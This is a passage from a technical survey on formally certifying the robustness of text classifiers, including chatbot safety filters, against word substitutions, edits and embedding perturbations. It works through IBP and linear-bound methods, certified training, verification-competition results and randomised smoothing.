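| Filter | Region | Perturbed sentences inside | Regions verified by ERAN | Regions verified by Marabou |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot questions | Cube, ε = 0.005 | 1.95% | 88.67% | – |
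| Robot questions | Cube, ε = 0.05 | 38.47% | 0.00% | 1.79% |
| Robot questions | Box around word changes | 47.67% | 1.80% | 11.69% |
| Medical questions | Cube, ε = 0.005 | 0.09% | 97.86% | – |
| Medical questions | Cube, ε = 0.05 | 28.49% | 5.00% | 37.96% |
| Medical questions | Box around rephrasings | 28.74% | 50.09% | 61.57% |

A high verification rate can mean little if the cubes contain few perturbed sentences. ERAN verified almost 98% of the smallest cubes around medical questions, but these cubes contained only 10 of the 11,209 perturbed sentences. Cubes ten times as wide contained over a quarter of the sentences, but ERAN could verify only one in twenty of those cubes.

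A region's shape matters as well as its size. For the robot questions, the boxes around word changes had about the same average volume as the larger cubes but contained more of the perturbed sentences. The share of boxes that Marabou verified was also more than six times the share of cubes. A ball is equally wide in every direction, so much of its volume comes from directions in which sentences rarely vary.

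Verification rates rose further when Casadio and colleagues trained the classifiers on the worst points they could find inside the boxes. Marabou then verified 45.12% of the word-change boxes and 82.24% of the rephrasing boxes, and test accuracy fell by about one percentage point in both cases. Adding the perturbed sentences to the training data instead did not help, and it reduced the verified share of rephrasing boxes from 61.57% to 38.22%.

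The share of sentences inside the boxes includes those in unverified boxes, so it can be higher than the share covered by a proof. If the verified boxes are mostly those with few sentences in them, the covered share could be far below 47.67%. The test sentences were also machine-made with the same kinds of edits that produced the boxes, so rewordings by real users might fall inside less often.

A verified box can also contain a sentence that differs in meaning from the original. Casadio and colleagues give the example "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?", which a language model rephrased as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?" The rephrasing no longer asks whether the chatbot is human. If its vector lies in the verified box, the proof guarantees that the filter will misclassify it. For a safety filter, this false alarm is less harmful than a missed question,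 but a box verified as harmless could also contain a dangerous request.

The proof also leaves out the encoder. It covers how the small classifier responds to a vector, but doesn't limit how far a typing error or a new word can move that vector, so a user can't tell from the size of an edit whether the certificate still applies. The user has to run the encoder on the new sentence and check whether the resulting vector lies in a verified box. At that point, running the small classifier too would give its prediction directly. To guarantee the prediction before seeing the new sentence, a verifier would also have to bound the encoder, which in these experiments was a transformer with 22 million parameters.

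## Certifying a list of allowed word substitutions

The simplest way to specify which edited texts a certificate covers is to list the words allowed at each position. A substitution set is the finite list for one position, including the original word. The verifier must prove that the margin stays positive for every text formed by choosing one word from each set.

Suppose the list for "good" in the two-neuron classifier contains "good", "fine" and "decent". A ball around "good" needs a radius of 0.6 to reach "decent". At that radius the linear bound is 1.5 − 1.8 = −0.3, so the proof fails. Most of the ball lies in directions where the list has no word, and with the list the verifier can ignore those directions.

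### Box and convex hull

The smallest box around the three words has x1 between 0.4 and 1 and x2 between 0.9 and 1.2. Its area is an eighth of the ball's. In this box, z1 is always positive and z2 lies between −0.8 and 0.1, so only the second neuron is unstable. Its chord is 0.111(z2 + 0.8), which gives

margin ≥ (x1 + x2) − 0.111(x1 − x2) − 0.089 − 0.5
= 0.889·x1 + 1.111·x2 − 0.589.

The verifier evaluates this bound at the three words:

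| Word | Embedding | Linear bound | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | (1, 1) | 1.411 | 1.5 |
| fine | (0.7, 1.2) | 1.367 | 1.4 |
| decent | (0.4, 0.9) | 0.767 | 0.8 |

The lowest value is 0.767, so the proof now covers "decent", which lay outside the certified ball.

The box still contains points that match no word. The upper limit of z2, 0.1, occurs at the corner (1, 0.9), which takes its first coordinate from "good" and its second from "decent". At the words themselves, z2 is 0, −0.5 and −0.5. If the verifier uses the range [−0.5, 0] instead, the neuron is stable, the bound becomes x1 + x2 − 0.5, and its minimum is the exact value, 0.8.

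The convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains the words, fits them more closely than the box. Here it is a triangle with less than half the box's area. A linear function reaches its minimum over a convex hull at one of the words, so checking the linear bound at each word gives its minimum over the triangle. IBP cannot propagate the triangle through the network because it keeps a separate range for each number. In this example, IBP still proves a margin of 0.7 from the box, so replacing the ball with the box was enough to certify "decent" without linear bounds.

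### The worst word at each position

With one position and three allowed words, we could check every version by running the network three times. But a text with 20 positions and nine allowed words at each has about 10^19 versions. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) report a median of 10^31 versions per film review in the IMDB collection.

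A linear bound makes enumeration unnecessary. For a text of n words it has the form

margin ≥ d + A_1 · e(w_1) + … + A_n · e(w_n),

where e(w_i) is the embedding of the word at position i and A_i contains the coefficients for that position. Each term depends on one word only, so the verifier can pick the word with the lowest term at each position and add up the results. With 20 positions and nine words each, that takes 180 short calculations. The sum is the exact minimum of the linear bound over all 10^19 texts, though the true margin may be higher.

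### A budget of changed words

A proof that lets every word change at once may demand more than a user needs. Xu and colleagues therefore allow at most δ changed words. Their method, part of the auto_LiRPA software, is a dynamic programme, which builds the answer from the answers to smaller problems. Let g(i, j) be the lowest value of the constant plus the first i terms when exactly j of those words have changed. Then

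g(i, j) = min( g(i−1, j) + A_i · e(w_i), g(i−1, j−1) + min over w′ of A_i · e(w′) ),

where w′ runs through the substitutes for word i. The first option keeps the word and the second replaces it. The final bound is the lowest g(n, j) for j from 0 to δ.

Take the text "a fine, moving film" and a linear bound with constant −0.2. The contributions of its words might be:

| Word | Contribution | Lowest contribution of a substitute | Drop |
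|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | no substitutes | – |
| fine | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| moving | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| film | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.2 |

The original text has a bound of 1.0. If all three words can change, the bound falls to −0.1 and the proof fails. With a budget of two, the programme reaches g(3, 2) = 0 after "moving" and g(4, 2) = 0.1 after "film", so the text is robust to any two substitutions. Since the terms are independent, 1.0 minus the two largest drops gives the same answer.

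Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019) describe an earlier, geometric method for a budget of δ substitutions in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*. They start with the points that represent all texts with one substitution, move each point away from the original text to δ times its distance, and take the convex hull of the original and the moved points, which they call a simplex. If two substitutions shift the text's vector by u and v, their joint effect u + v is the average of 2u and 2v, so the simplex for δ = 2 contains the resulting point.

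Stretching the region makes it loose. In the example, the simplex for two changes includes a point where "fine" alone moves twice as far, which lowers the bound by 2 × 0.5, to zero. The dynamic programme requires the two changes to be in different words, so its bound is 0.1. For one change, the two methods give the same bound.

The simplex also requires an affine first layer, because Huang, Stanforth and colleagues pass each corner through that layer before switching to intervals. Xu and colleagues point out that in a transformer whose first layer treats each position separately, the simplex makes each word's range wider than if every word could change at once. They therefore ignore the budget when applying IBP to transformers and LSTMs, while their linear bounds can use it in any architecture.

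### The first certificates for word lists

Both 2019 papers used IBP rather than linear bounds. Jia and colleagues chose up to eight substitutes for each word from its neighbours in a counter-fitted embedding. At test time, they used a language model to remove substitutes that made the surrounding text much less probable. All words that still had substitutes could be replaced at once.

The experiments used film reviews from IMDB and sentence pairs from SNLI, where the classifier decides whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The bag-of-words network averages or sums word vectors and ignores word order. In the table, accuracy under attack is the share of texts still classified correctly after a genetic algorithm searched for harmful substitutions. The true share of robust texts lies between the two percentages in each row.

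| Dataset and network | Training | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, convolutional | Ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| IMDB, convolutional | With random substitutions | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| IMDB, convolutional | Certified | 75.0% | 74.2% |
| IMDB, LSTM | Certified | 64.7% | 63.0% |
| IMDB, bag of words | Certified | 70.5% | 68.9% |
| SNLI, attention | Ordinary | 40.3% | 1.4% |
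| SNLI, attention | Certified | 73.7% | 72.4% |

Certified training, explained below, narrows the gap to less than two points in every case. The gap is 35 points for the network trained with random substitutions, and it is impossible to tell from the figures how much comes from loose bounds and how much from attacks that the search missed. Certifying 1,000 reviews with the robust convolutional network took 5 seconds, while attacking them took more than 3 hours.

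Huang, Stanforth and colleagues used smaller lists, so they could try every allowed text and measure the true robust accuracy. They took their word lists from PPDB, a database of paraphrases, and filtered them by part of speech. They also tested typing errors that replace a character with its neighbour on the keyboard. All their networks were shallow and convolutional. The results in the table allow up to three changes for the SST networks and up to two for the AG News networks.

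| Task | Training | Ordinary accuracy | Under attack | Every allowed text tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST, words | Ordinary | 84.8% | 71.3% | 69.8% |
| SST, words | On attacked texts | 85.0% | 76.8% | 74.6% |
| SST, words | Certified | 81.7% | 77.2% | 76.5% |
| SST, characters | Ordinary | 79.8% | 36.5% | 10.3% |
| SST, characters | On attacked texts | 79.0% | 74.9% | 25.8% |
| SST, characters | Certified | 74.2% | 73.1% | 73.1% |
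| AG News, characters | Ordinary | 89.5% | 75.4% | 65.1% |
| AG News, characters | Certified | 87.6% | 87.1% | 87.1% |

An exhaustive check showed that training on attacked texts was much less effective than certified training, though the two had looked almost equally good when tested with the attack. On SST with character substitutions, the robust accuracy of the network trained on attacked texts was 74.9% under the attack but 25.8% under the exhaustive check, because the network had learned to resist that particular attack rather than typing errors in general.

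This effect is much smaller in the word-level results, probably because there were fewer versions to search. An SST sentence had at most 5,136 versions with up to three changed words, compared with 1.4 million for characters. Running the network on a few thousand versions is practical and gives an exact answer, so a verifier is most useful for longer lists and larger budgets.

### Why ordinary networks certify poorly

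Two sets of weights can give the same scores but very different IBP intervals, because IBP does not account for cancellation. Ordinary training optimizes only for correct answers, so it does not steer the weights towards the set that is easier to certify.

The word vectors can make the bounds loose even before the first layer. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues suspected that synonyms lay so far apart that the region enclosing them covered much of the embedding space. When they switched to counter-fitted vectors, IBP verified up to 33.2% more examples for an ordinarily trained network.

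Certified training adds the verifier's bound to the objective. Jia and colleagues minimise

(1 − κ) × ordinary loss + κ × upper bound on the worst loss,

where κ sets the weight of robustness. The bound consists of differentiable operations, so standard gradient methods can lower it. The network learns weights that keep the intervals narrow as well as answers that are correct.

Jia and colleagues began training with each box shrunk towards the original word and enlarged it as training proceeded, just as Gowal and colleagues gradually raised ε. Without this schedule, certified accuracy on held-out IMDB reviews fell from 72.5% to 67.6% for the convolutional network and from 62.5% to 43.7% for the LSTM.

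They also insert a trainable layer that transforms each word's GloVe vector before the verifier draws the box. The layer can move the vectors of a group of synonyms so that a box fits them well. Certified accuracy was at most 52.2% when the model used the original vectors or the verifier drew the box before this layer.

Training for robustness lowers accuracy on unchanged texts. Accuracy fell from 89% to 81% for the convolutional network on IMDB, and from 83% to 79% for the bag-of-words network on SNLI. The robust IMDB network classified only 86% of its own training reviews correctly, so overfitting does not explain the loss. Making the network deeper or wider did not help, but Jia and colleagues suggest that better optimisation or tighter bounds might help.

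### What linear bounds add to IBP

Xu and colleagues tested tighter bounds on SST-2, with substitution lists built by Jia and colleagues' method and a budget of one to six words. Their transformer had one layer and no division in its layer normalisation. Their LSTM also had one layer and read each sentence in both directions. After ordinary training, the certified accuracies were:

| Network | Unchanged texts | IBP, any budget | Linear bounds, one word | Linear bounds, six words |
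|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 82.0% | 0.6% | 65.0% | 38.7% |
| LSTM | 84.9% | 0.6% | 0% | 0% |

With linear bounds, the transformer's otherwise useless certificate covered most test sentences for a single substitution. The forward mode alone certified 60.6%, and a backward pass from the output added 4.4 points. Neither method worked for the LSTM. Its sentences could have up to 32 tokens, and a recurrent network adds relaxation error at each one.

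Certified training almost removes the advantage of tighter bounds over IBP, because the network learns to keep IBP's intervals narrow. Xu and colleagues trained and verified transformers and LSTMs either with IBP alone or with IBP inside the network and a backward pass from the output. At a budget of six substitutions, the transformer's certified accuracy, averaged over five training runs, was 76.6% with IBP alone and 77.4% with the backward pass. The standard deviations were 0.3 and 0.2 points, so this gain is probably real. The LSTM's gain, from 76.2% to 76.6%, is well within the variation between runs.

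The budget hardly affected these certified networks, because the last stage of training used IBP, which assumes that every word can change. When Xu and colleagues trained a transformer with linear bounds throughout and a budget of one, accuracy on unchanged texts rose slightly, from 78.5% to 79.2%. Certified accuracy was 77.0% for one substitution and 73.9% for six. Training for fewer changes thus slightly improved accuracy on unchanged texts but reduced robustness to more changes.

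auto_LiRPA has remained in use. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that alpha,beta-CROWN, a verifier built on it, won that year's competition. The ranking combines many kinds of verification problems, so it does not measure performance on word lists.

### Bringing listed words together

If synonyms had identical vectors, substituting one for another could never change a prediction. Jia and colleagues considered merging words in this way, but a word's synonyms have synonyms of their own. Merging all the words linked like this would put 19,122 of the 50,000 words in their vocabulary into one group that includes "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

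Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness-Aware Word Embedding Improves Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, move synonyms closer without merging them. Their training loss, called EIBC, is

size of the synonym box − average of min(distance to a random non-synonym, α) + α.

The size of the box depends on the largest distance from the word to any synonym in each coordinate. In the main experiments, it is the sum of these distances. For "good" with the synonyms "fine" and "decent", the largest distances are 0.6 and 0.2, so the size is 0.8. Moving "decent" from (0.4, 0.9) to (0.7, 0.9) would reduce the size to 0.5. The second term pushes words with different meanings apart, but only up to the distance α, so that the embedding does not expand without limit.

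Wang and colleagues combined this loss with two kinds of training for a convolutional network. The table gives certified accuracies with the same kind of word list that Jia and colleagues used.

| Training | IMDB | Yelp | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 76.73% | 88.72% | 69.15% |
| EIBC, then ordinary training | 72.37% | 89.51% | 66.86% |
| EIBC and IBP | 84.78% | 93.66% | 76.95% |

With a suitable embedding, even ordinary training comes close to IBP training. But Wang and colleagues had to stop ordinary training after one pass through the data, because continuing lowered certified accuracy.

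EIBC raises certified accuracy by 5 to 8 points over IBP training on the same network. The choice of network and training settings can make as large a difference. On IMDB, Wang and colleagues list 67.83% for the simpler convolutional network from 2019, about 9 points below their own IBP baseline. Jia and colleagues had reported 74.2% for that simpler network on their sample of 1,000 reviews.

Depth is a harder obstacle for interval-based training. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022), which proposes a competing method based on randomised smoothing, reports that IBP gave no usable certificate for BERT. It attributes this to the intervals growing exponentially with the number of layers.

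### Insertions, deletions and other edits

Substitution lists keep the number of words fixed. *Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2020) lets users describe other edits, including insertions, deletions and swaps, in a small programming language. Its training method searches for harmful examples of one group of edits and encloses all results of the rest in a region that it can bound. Because the search can miss the worst edit, training alone does not prove robustness to the first group.

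After their work on training, Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2021) introduced ARC, a verifier that proves the robustness of LSTMs, in *Certified Robustness to Programmable Transformations in LSTMs*. An LSTM reads a text one word at a time, and ARC carries whole sets of possible inputs through these steps, so it doesn't have to process each edited text separately.

A 100-word text has 166,751 versions with up to three words deleted, but a verifier can cover them all with about 400 regions of LSTM states. Let H(i, j) be a region containing every state the LSTM can reach after the first i words of the original text, with j of them deleted. If the LSTM reads word i, its new state follows from a state in H(i−1, j). If word i is deleted, the state carries over unchanged from H(i−1, j−1). The verifier makes H(i, j) large enough to enclose both possibilities. This reduces precision, because each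 region must cover states from many different texts.

We can check every deletion of one word from a 20-word text without a special verifier, by running the network 20 times. In a network that adds up its word vectors, such as Jia and colleagues' bag-of-words model for SNLI, deleting a word has the same effect as replacing its vector with zeros. Adding the zero vector to each substitution set therefore covers deletions, with or without a limit on the number of changes. This doesn't work for a convolutional network, because deleting a word makes the words on either side of it adjacent.

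Huang, Stanforth and colleagues used IBP to verify character-level networks against typing errors that replace one character with another. Subword models remain a problem, because a substitute word may split into a different number of pieces than the original. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* describes IBP methods as inapplicable to both kinds of model, which is too strong for character-level ones.

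### What the guarantee inherits from the list

A certificate covers only the listed substitutions, and many words have few or none. In Jia and colleagues' vocabulary, 24,389 of the 50,000 words have no neighbours, so the certificate covers no substitutions for them, even if a dictionary gives many synonyms.

A network's certified accuracy can rise if it bases its predictions on words that have no listed substitutes, although a user could still change those words. Jia and colleagues partly prevented this on IMDB by deleting every word outside the counter-fitted vocabulary, since those words could never have substitutes. Xu and colleagues kept every word that appeared at least twice in their training data, so their networks had more opportunity to rely on words without substitutes.

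The guarantee also depends on which text the verifier started from. If "decent" is on the list for "good", the certificate for a review with "good" covers the version with "decent". But "decent" may have a substitute that is not on the list for "good", so an apparently harmless change to the version with "decent" can produce a text that the certificate does not cover.

Lists can also contain words that change the meaning. Jia and colleagues based theirs on earlier work in which human judges found that the attacked texts kept their original labels. But some of the substitutions the attack made in their own experiments are doubtful. It changed "beautiful movie" to "handsome movie", "badly written" to "desperately written", and "till" to "unless". In another review, it replaced "marred" with "tempered" in a description of a ridiculous subplot's effect on a film, which softens the criticism.

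The language model checks each substitute against the original text, not against the other changes. Substitutions that are acceptable separately can therefore combine into a sentence that nobody would write. Certified training requires the network to classify these sentences correctly too, which may account for some of the accuracy lost on ordinary texts.

If an entry on the list reverses the correct label, a successful proof guarantees that the classifier makes a mistake, as with an antonym inside a certified ball. With "bad" on the list for "good", the two-neuron classifier could not get a certificate, because its margin at "bad" is −0.1 and it correctly changes class. A stricter filter would remove more of these entries, but it would also remove some real synonyms, so the guarantee would cover fewer changes of wording.

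## Model size, running time and other kinds of certificate

The standard version of BERT has 12 layers and represents each token by 768 numbers. The deepest text transformers that Liu and colleagues certified had six layers. Loose bounds, memory and running time are all obstacles to certifying larger networks.

### How cost grows with the classifier

Suppose a transformer represents each of n input tokens by d numbers, and k of the tokens can be perturbed. With the forward mode inside attention, the verifier stores a lower and an upper bound for each of the n × d numbers in a layer. Each bound has k × d coefficients, one for each input number that can change, so there are 2nkd² coefficients per layer.

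At four bytes each, these coefficients take up about 10 megabytes for 20 tokens with 256 numbers per token, if only one token may move. For a network of BERT's width that reads 128 tokens, they take up 604 megabytes if one token may move and 77 gigabytes if all of them may. The latter is more than three times the memory of the largest graphics card available to entrants in the 2026 verification competition.

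Operation counts grow at different rates in different parts of the network. The table gives the factor by which each count rises when one quantity doubles and the others stay the same.

| Quantity that doubles | Stored coefficients | Work on attention's products | Work in the feed-forward part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the text | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Tokens that may move | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Numbers per token | 4 | 4 | 8 |

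If every token can be perturbed, doubling the text length also doubles the number of perturbed tokens, so the computation for the products in attention increases eightfold.

Running time grows at least in proportion to the number of layers. In the purely backward mode the growth is roughly quadratic, but measured times can rise faster. In Liu and colleagues' tests on SST, the 2020 verifier took about 190 times as long per radius with six layers as with one, while quadratic growth would make it 36 times as long.

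Each of these radii covers only one position. Computing a separate radius for every word of a 20-word text takes almost four minutes with six layers, at 11.4 seconds per radius, and more than five hours with o-BuFFeT, at 974 seconds per radius.

The running time of branch and bound is harder to predict, because it depends on how many neurons the verifier has to split. Ladner and colleagues describe tests on image classifiers in which alpha,beta-CROWN had a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. At a perturbation of 2/255 per pixel, it ran out of time on 6.6% of images for one network and 14.3% for a wider version. At 8/255, it ran out of time on 1.3% of images for both widths.

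### Which text classifiers are within reach

The table brings together the sizes and costs that researchers have reported for different text classifiers.

| Classifier | Size | Change covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter on sentence vectors | one hidden layer, 128 neurons | a box of sentence vectors | exact answer within 20 seconds |
| Convolutional, with certified training | shallow | listed substitutes for every word | proof in about 0.005 seconds per review |
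| Transformer or LSTM, with certified training | one layer | up to six listed substitutions | about 77% certified accuracy on SST-2 |
| Transformer, with ordinary training | up to six layers | one word's embedding | a certified radius in 11 to 974 seconds (six layers) |

Some larger networks have certificates that fall short of a proof. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* covers BERT-tiny (two layers, 128 numbers per token and 4.4 million parameters) and GPT-2 (12 layers and 124 million parameters). The method starts from the network's derivatives and widens the resulting region by a safety multiplier. With a multiplier of 2, sampling and attacks contradicted none of the results in 450 tests. Raising the multiplier from 1.5 to 2 lowered the paper's headline figure, the share of inputs certified at a radius of 0.002, from 54% to 40%.

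The multiplier is based on tests rather than a theorem, so an untested point could still violate one of these certificates. The certificates are useful evidence about larger networks, but they don't make sound verification possible for GPT-2.

### The text benchmark in the verification competitions

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition has compared verifiers every year since 2020. The organisers run all tools on cloud computers of equal cost. A tool gains 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer.

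Only one of the benchmarks described for 2025 and 2026, safeNLP, concerns text. Casadio and three colleagues built it from versions of their two chatbot safety filters that they had trained to resist attacks within the boxes to be verified.

Every instance specifies a box around the vectors of a sentence's variants. The tool has 20 seconds to prove that the filter recognises every point in the box or find one it misses. There were 1,080 instances each year. Ladner and colleagues mention two networks in their description of the 2026 benchmark but count only one in their statistics.

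For 2025, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, give these results:

| Tool, 2025 | Proved | Refuted | Left open | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| alpha,beta-CROWN | 433 | 647 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 425 | 645 | 10 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 331 | 647 | 102 | 0 |
| nnenum | 340 | 636 | 104 | 0 |
| CORA | 338 | 644 | 97 | 1 |
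| SobolBox | 795 | 215 | 49 | 21 |
| NNV | 172 | 176 | 732 | 0 |

In 2026, thirteen tools took part in this benchmark:

| Tool, 2026 | Proved | Refuted | Left open | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| alpha,beta-CROWN | 418 | 662 | 0 | 0 |
| Vibecheck | 418 | 662 | 0 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 387 | 660 | 33 | 0 |
| Bright | 278 | 659 | 143 | 0 |
| NNV | 254 | 645 | 181 | 0 |
| CORA | 258 | 639 | 183 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 161 | 662 | 257 | 0 |
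| n2v | 161 | 644 | 275 | 0 |
| ACT | 139 | 585 | 356 | 0 |
| SobolBox | 0 | 203 | 877 | 0 |
| nnenum | 262 | 579 | 185 | 54 |
| NeuralSAT | 390 | 573 | 31 | 86 |
| Agate | 162 | 0 | 257 | 661 |

The best tools either proved or disproved the safety of every box, so loose bounds do not explain why only about 40% were safe. Each of the other 60% contains at least one vector that the filter misses, though that vector does not necessarily belong to a sentence.

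SuperSimple searches for a counterexample, then tries CROWN and alpha-CROWN without splitting neurons. It found all 662 counterexamples but verified only 161 of the 418 safe boxes (39%). With a single hidden layer, the computed range of every hidden neuron is exact, so the looseness comes entirely from relaxing that layer's ReLUs. Both leading tools also split neurons, and they verified the remaining 257 boxes within the time limit.

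The described benchmarks include no text transformer. The closest is a set of 200 image problems for two vision transformers with two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters. The benchmark's designers replaced layer normalisation with batch normalisation, which is an affine map after training. They also removed images that plain CROWN could certify or that an attack could break. alpha,beta-CROWN proved 125 of the 200 in 2025 and 123 in 2026.

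ACT received credit for all 200 in 2026, but this result needs independent confirmation. The benchmark's designers removed the images with known counterexamples, and they warn that it is therefore unlikely to expose a false proof.

A network's parameter count is a poor guide to how hard the network is to verify. In 2026, alpha,beta-CROWN solved all 18 problems for an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Some of these problems allowed only one pixel to change, which leaves most of the network's activity almost fixed.

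### Real numbers and rounded numbers

A proof by linear bounds usually treats weights and neuron outputs as real numbers, but a computer rounds after almost every operation. With 32-bit floating-point numbers, which hold about seven decimal digits, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, while subtracting 100,000,000 from itself and then adding 1 gives 1. Different processors can add the terms of a long sum in different orders, so the same network can compute slightly different margins for the same text.

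Kaulen and colleagues encountered this problem in 2025, when some counterexamples changed the prediction on one computer but not on another. They therefore scored the competition twice, once with exact replay and once with a tolerance of one millionth.

The choice between exact replay and the tolerance had a large effect on SobolBox, which samples a network's outputs and treats the extremes it finds as bounds. Its developer acknowledges that its proofs are unsound. With exact replay, it received credit for 795 proofs on safeNLP, although alpha,beta-CROWN had refuted 647 of the 1,080 instances. At least 362 instances must therefore have counted as both proved and refuted. With the tolerance, SobolBox kept credit for 413 proofs and had 403 wrong answers.

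A tolerance can also create counterexamples that do not exist in the original problem. If the permitted box ends at 1, a tolerance could accept a point at 1.0000005, which lies outside it. In 2026 the organisers therefore required every counterexample to lie exactly inside the box. They ran the network in one fixed software environment and accepted outputs that missed the required condition by at most 0.0001. Counterexamples that relied on this output tolerance earned points but could not overturn another tool's proof.

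The stricter check probably explains NeuralSAT's 86 wrong answers in 2026. Its valid and rejected refutations total 659, close to the 662 instances that other tools refuted. Agate's developer attributes its poor result to a bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. A penalty in the table therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a tool produced a false proof.

The competition rules make the scoring reproducible, but they do not make a proof valid for the rounded network. For that, the verifier must round its own lower bounds down and its upper bounds up, so that its rounding never makes a range too narrow. It must also widen each neuron's range to cover the rounding in the classifier itself.

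For a sum of m products, a standard error bound is

|computed sum − exact sum| ≤ γ (|w_1 x_1| + … + |w_m x_m|), with γ = mu/(1 − mu),

where u is about 0.00000006 for 32-bit numbers. This holds for any order of addition, as long as no number is too large or too small for the format. For 768 products, γ is about 0.000046. If the absolute values of the products add up to 100, the allowance is 0.0046. The verifier carries these allowances through later layers like any other uncertainty.

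The allowance has little effect when the margin is large. In the two-neuron classifier for "good", a total allowance of 0.003 would lower the bound from 1.5 − 3ε to 1.497 − 3ε and the certified radius from 0.5 to 0.499. Deep networks need larger allowances because each layer can magnify errors from earlier layers.

PyRAT's developers claim floating-point soundness for its calculations on CPUs, but not on GPUs. Ladner and colleagues say another long-term goal for the competition is to have tools produce proofs that others can check.

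### Certifying a vote

Randomised smoothing runs the classifier on many random versions of a text and returns the class predicted most often, without bounding the network's layers. The certificate covers this vote, called the smoothed classifier, but does not cover a single run of the original network. The running time per text is the number of samples times the time for one run, so the method can handle networks that are far too large for linear bounds.

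RanMASK (2021) hides most of the words at random. Suppose that it keeps s of the n words and an attacker replaces r words. A random version contains none of the replaced words with probability

C(n − r, s) / C(n, s),

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s items from n. In those versions the attack has no effect. The share of votes for the winning class can therefore fall by at most β, which is 1 minus this probability. If the share stays above one half, the class cannot change.

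For a 20-word text with four words kept, β is 0.20 for one replaced word, 0.37 for two and 0.51 for three. A winning share of 0.90 therefore certifies two replacements, since 0.90 − 0.37 = 0.53, which is above 0.5. Three replacements can't be certified, because even a share of 1 would leave only 0.49. Keeping only two words would allow certificates for up to five replacements, but the network would have to classify the text from a tenth of its words.

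RanMASK certified more than half of the AG News texts against any five word replacements, and more than half of the SST-2 texts against any two. The replacements can be any words, so the user doesn't need a substitution list or an embedding radius.

In practice the guarantee is probabilistic, because the verifier estimates the winning share from a sample. If all 1,000 random versions get the same class, the true share is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, so about one certificate in 1,000 could be false. For a short text, the verifier could remove this uncertainty by trying every choice of words. Keeping four words out of 20, for example, gives 4,845 choices.

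Smoothing can also add random noise to the embeddings. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ in every coordinate, and the winning class has a share p above one half, the vote is safe within an l2 radius of

σ Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. A share of 0.933 gives a radius of 1.5σ. More noise increases the radius for a given share, but it also makes the texts harder to classify, which lowers the share.

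Text-CRS (2023) adds noise to the embeddings and randomly changes the word order. It gives probabilistic certificates, again for a smoothed classifier, against synonym substitution, reordering, insertion and deletion. Its main results are certified accuracies for all four operations, whereas earlier certificates based on smoothing covered only substitution.

### Certificates for edit distance

Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into another. Random masking handles insertions badly, because they shift all the later words. CERT-ED (2024) deletes words instead of masking them. Once an inserted word is deleted, the remaining text is the same as it was before the insertion.

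If the method deletes each word independently with probability q, it removes r given words together with probability q^r. A text within r edits of the original differs from it only in words that this deletion can remove. The winning share can therefore fall by at most 1 − q^r, and the certificate holds if

p − (1 − q^r) > 1/2.

With q = 0.9, three edits can lower the share by 0.271, so a share above 0.771 is enough to certify three edits. A share of 0.98 certifies six. But at this value of q the network receives only about ten words of a 100-word text, which again limits accuracy.

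Like RanMASK, CERT-ED gives a probabilistic guarantee for the smoothed classifier. It outperformed RanMASK on four of five datasets, both in accuracy and in the number of texts its certificates cover. Its coverage is larger partly by definition, since a limit on edits also allows texts of other lengths.

*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (2025) gives a deterministic guarantee for the original classifier. Levenshtein distance is edit distance, here counted in characters. The method computes a Lipschitz constant, which limits how much the output can change per edit. Dividing the margin by this constant gives the number of edits the prediction can withstand.

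A small convolutional network shows why such a limit exists. Suppose its filter reads three characters at a time, and the margin is a constant plus the sum of the filter's outputs, each between 0 and 0.2. Replacing a character changes at most three outputs. Inserting one removes two outputs and adds three, while deleting one removes three and adds two. The other outputs may move but keep their values. One edit can therefore lower the margin by at most 0.6. Two edits can lower it by at most 1.2, so a margin of 1.5 withstands any two edits, but the bound does not guarantee that it withstands a third.

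The published method computes its constants from the weights of convolutional classifiers and trains the networks to keep these constants small. One run of the network then gives both the prediction and its certificate. On AG News, certified accuracy was 38.80% for one edit and 13.93% for two. Certification was about 10,000 times faster than with earlier methods.

Exhaustive testing is still possible for one edit, because a 100-character headline with an alphabet of 70 symbols has about 14,000 one-edit versions. Two edits produce roughly 100 million versions, while the Lipschitz certificate still takes one run.
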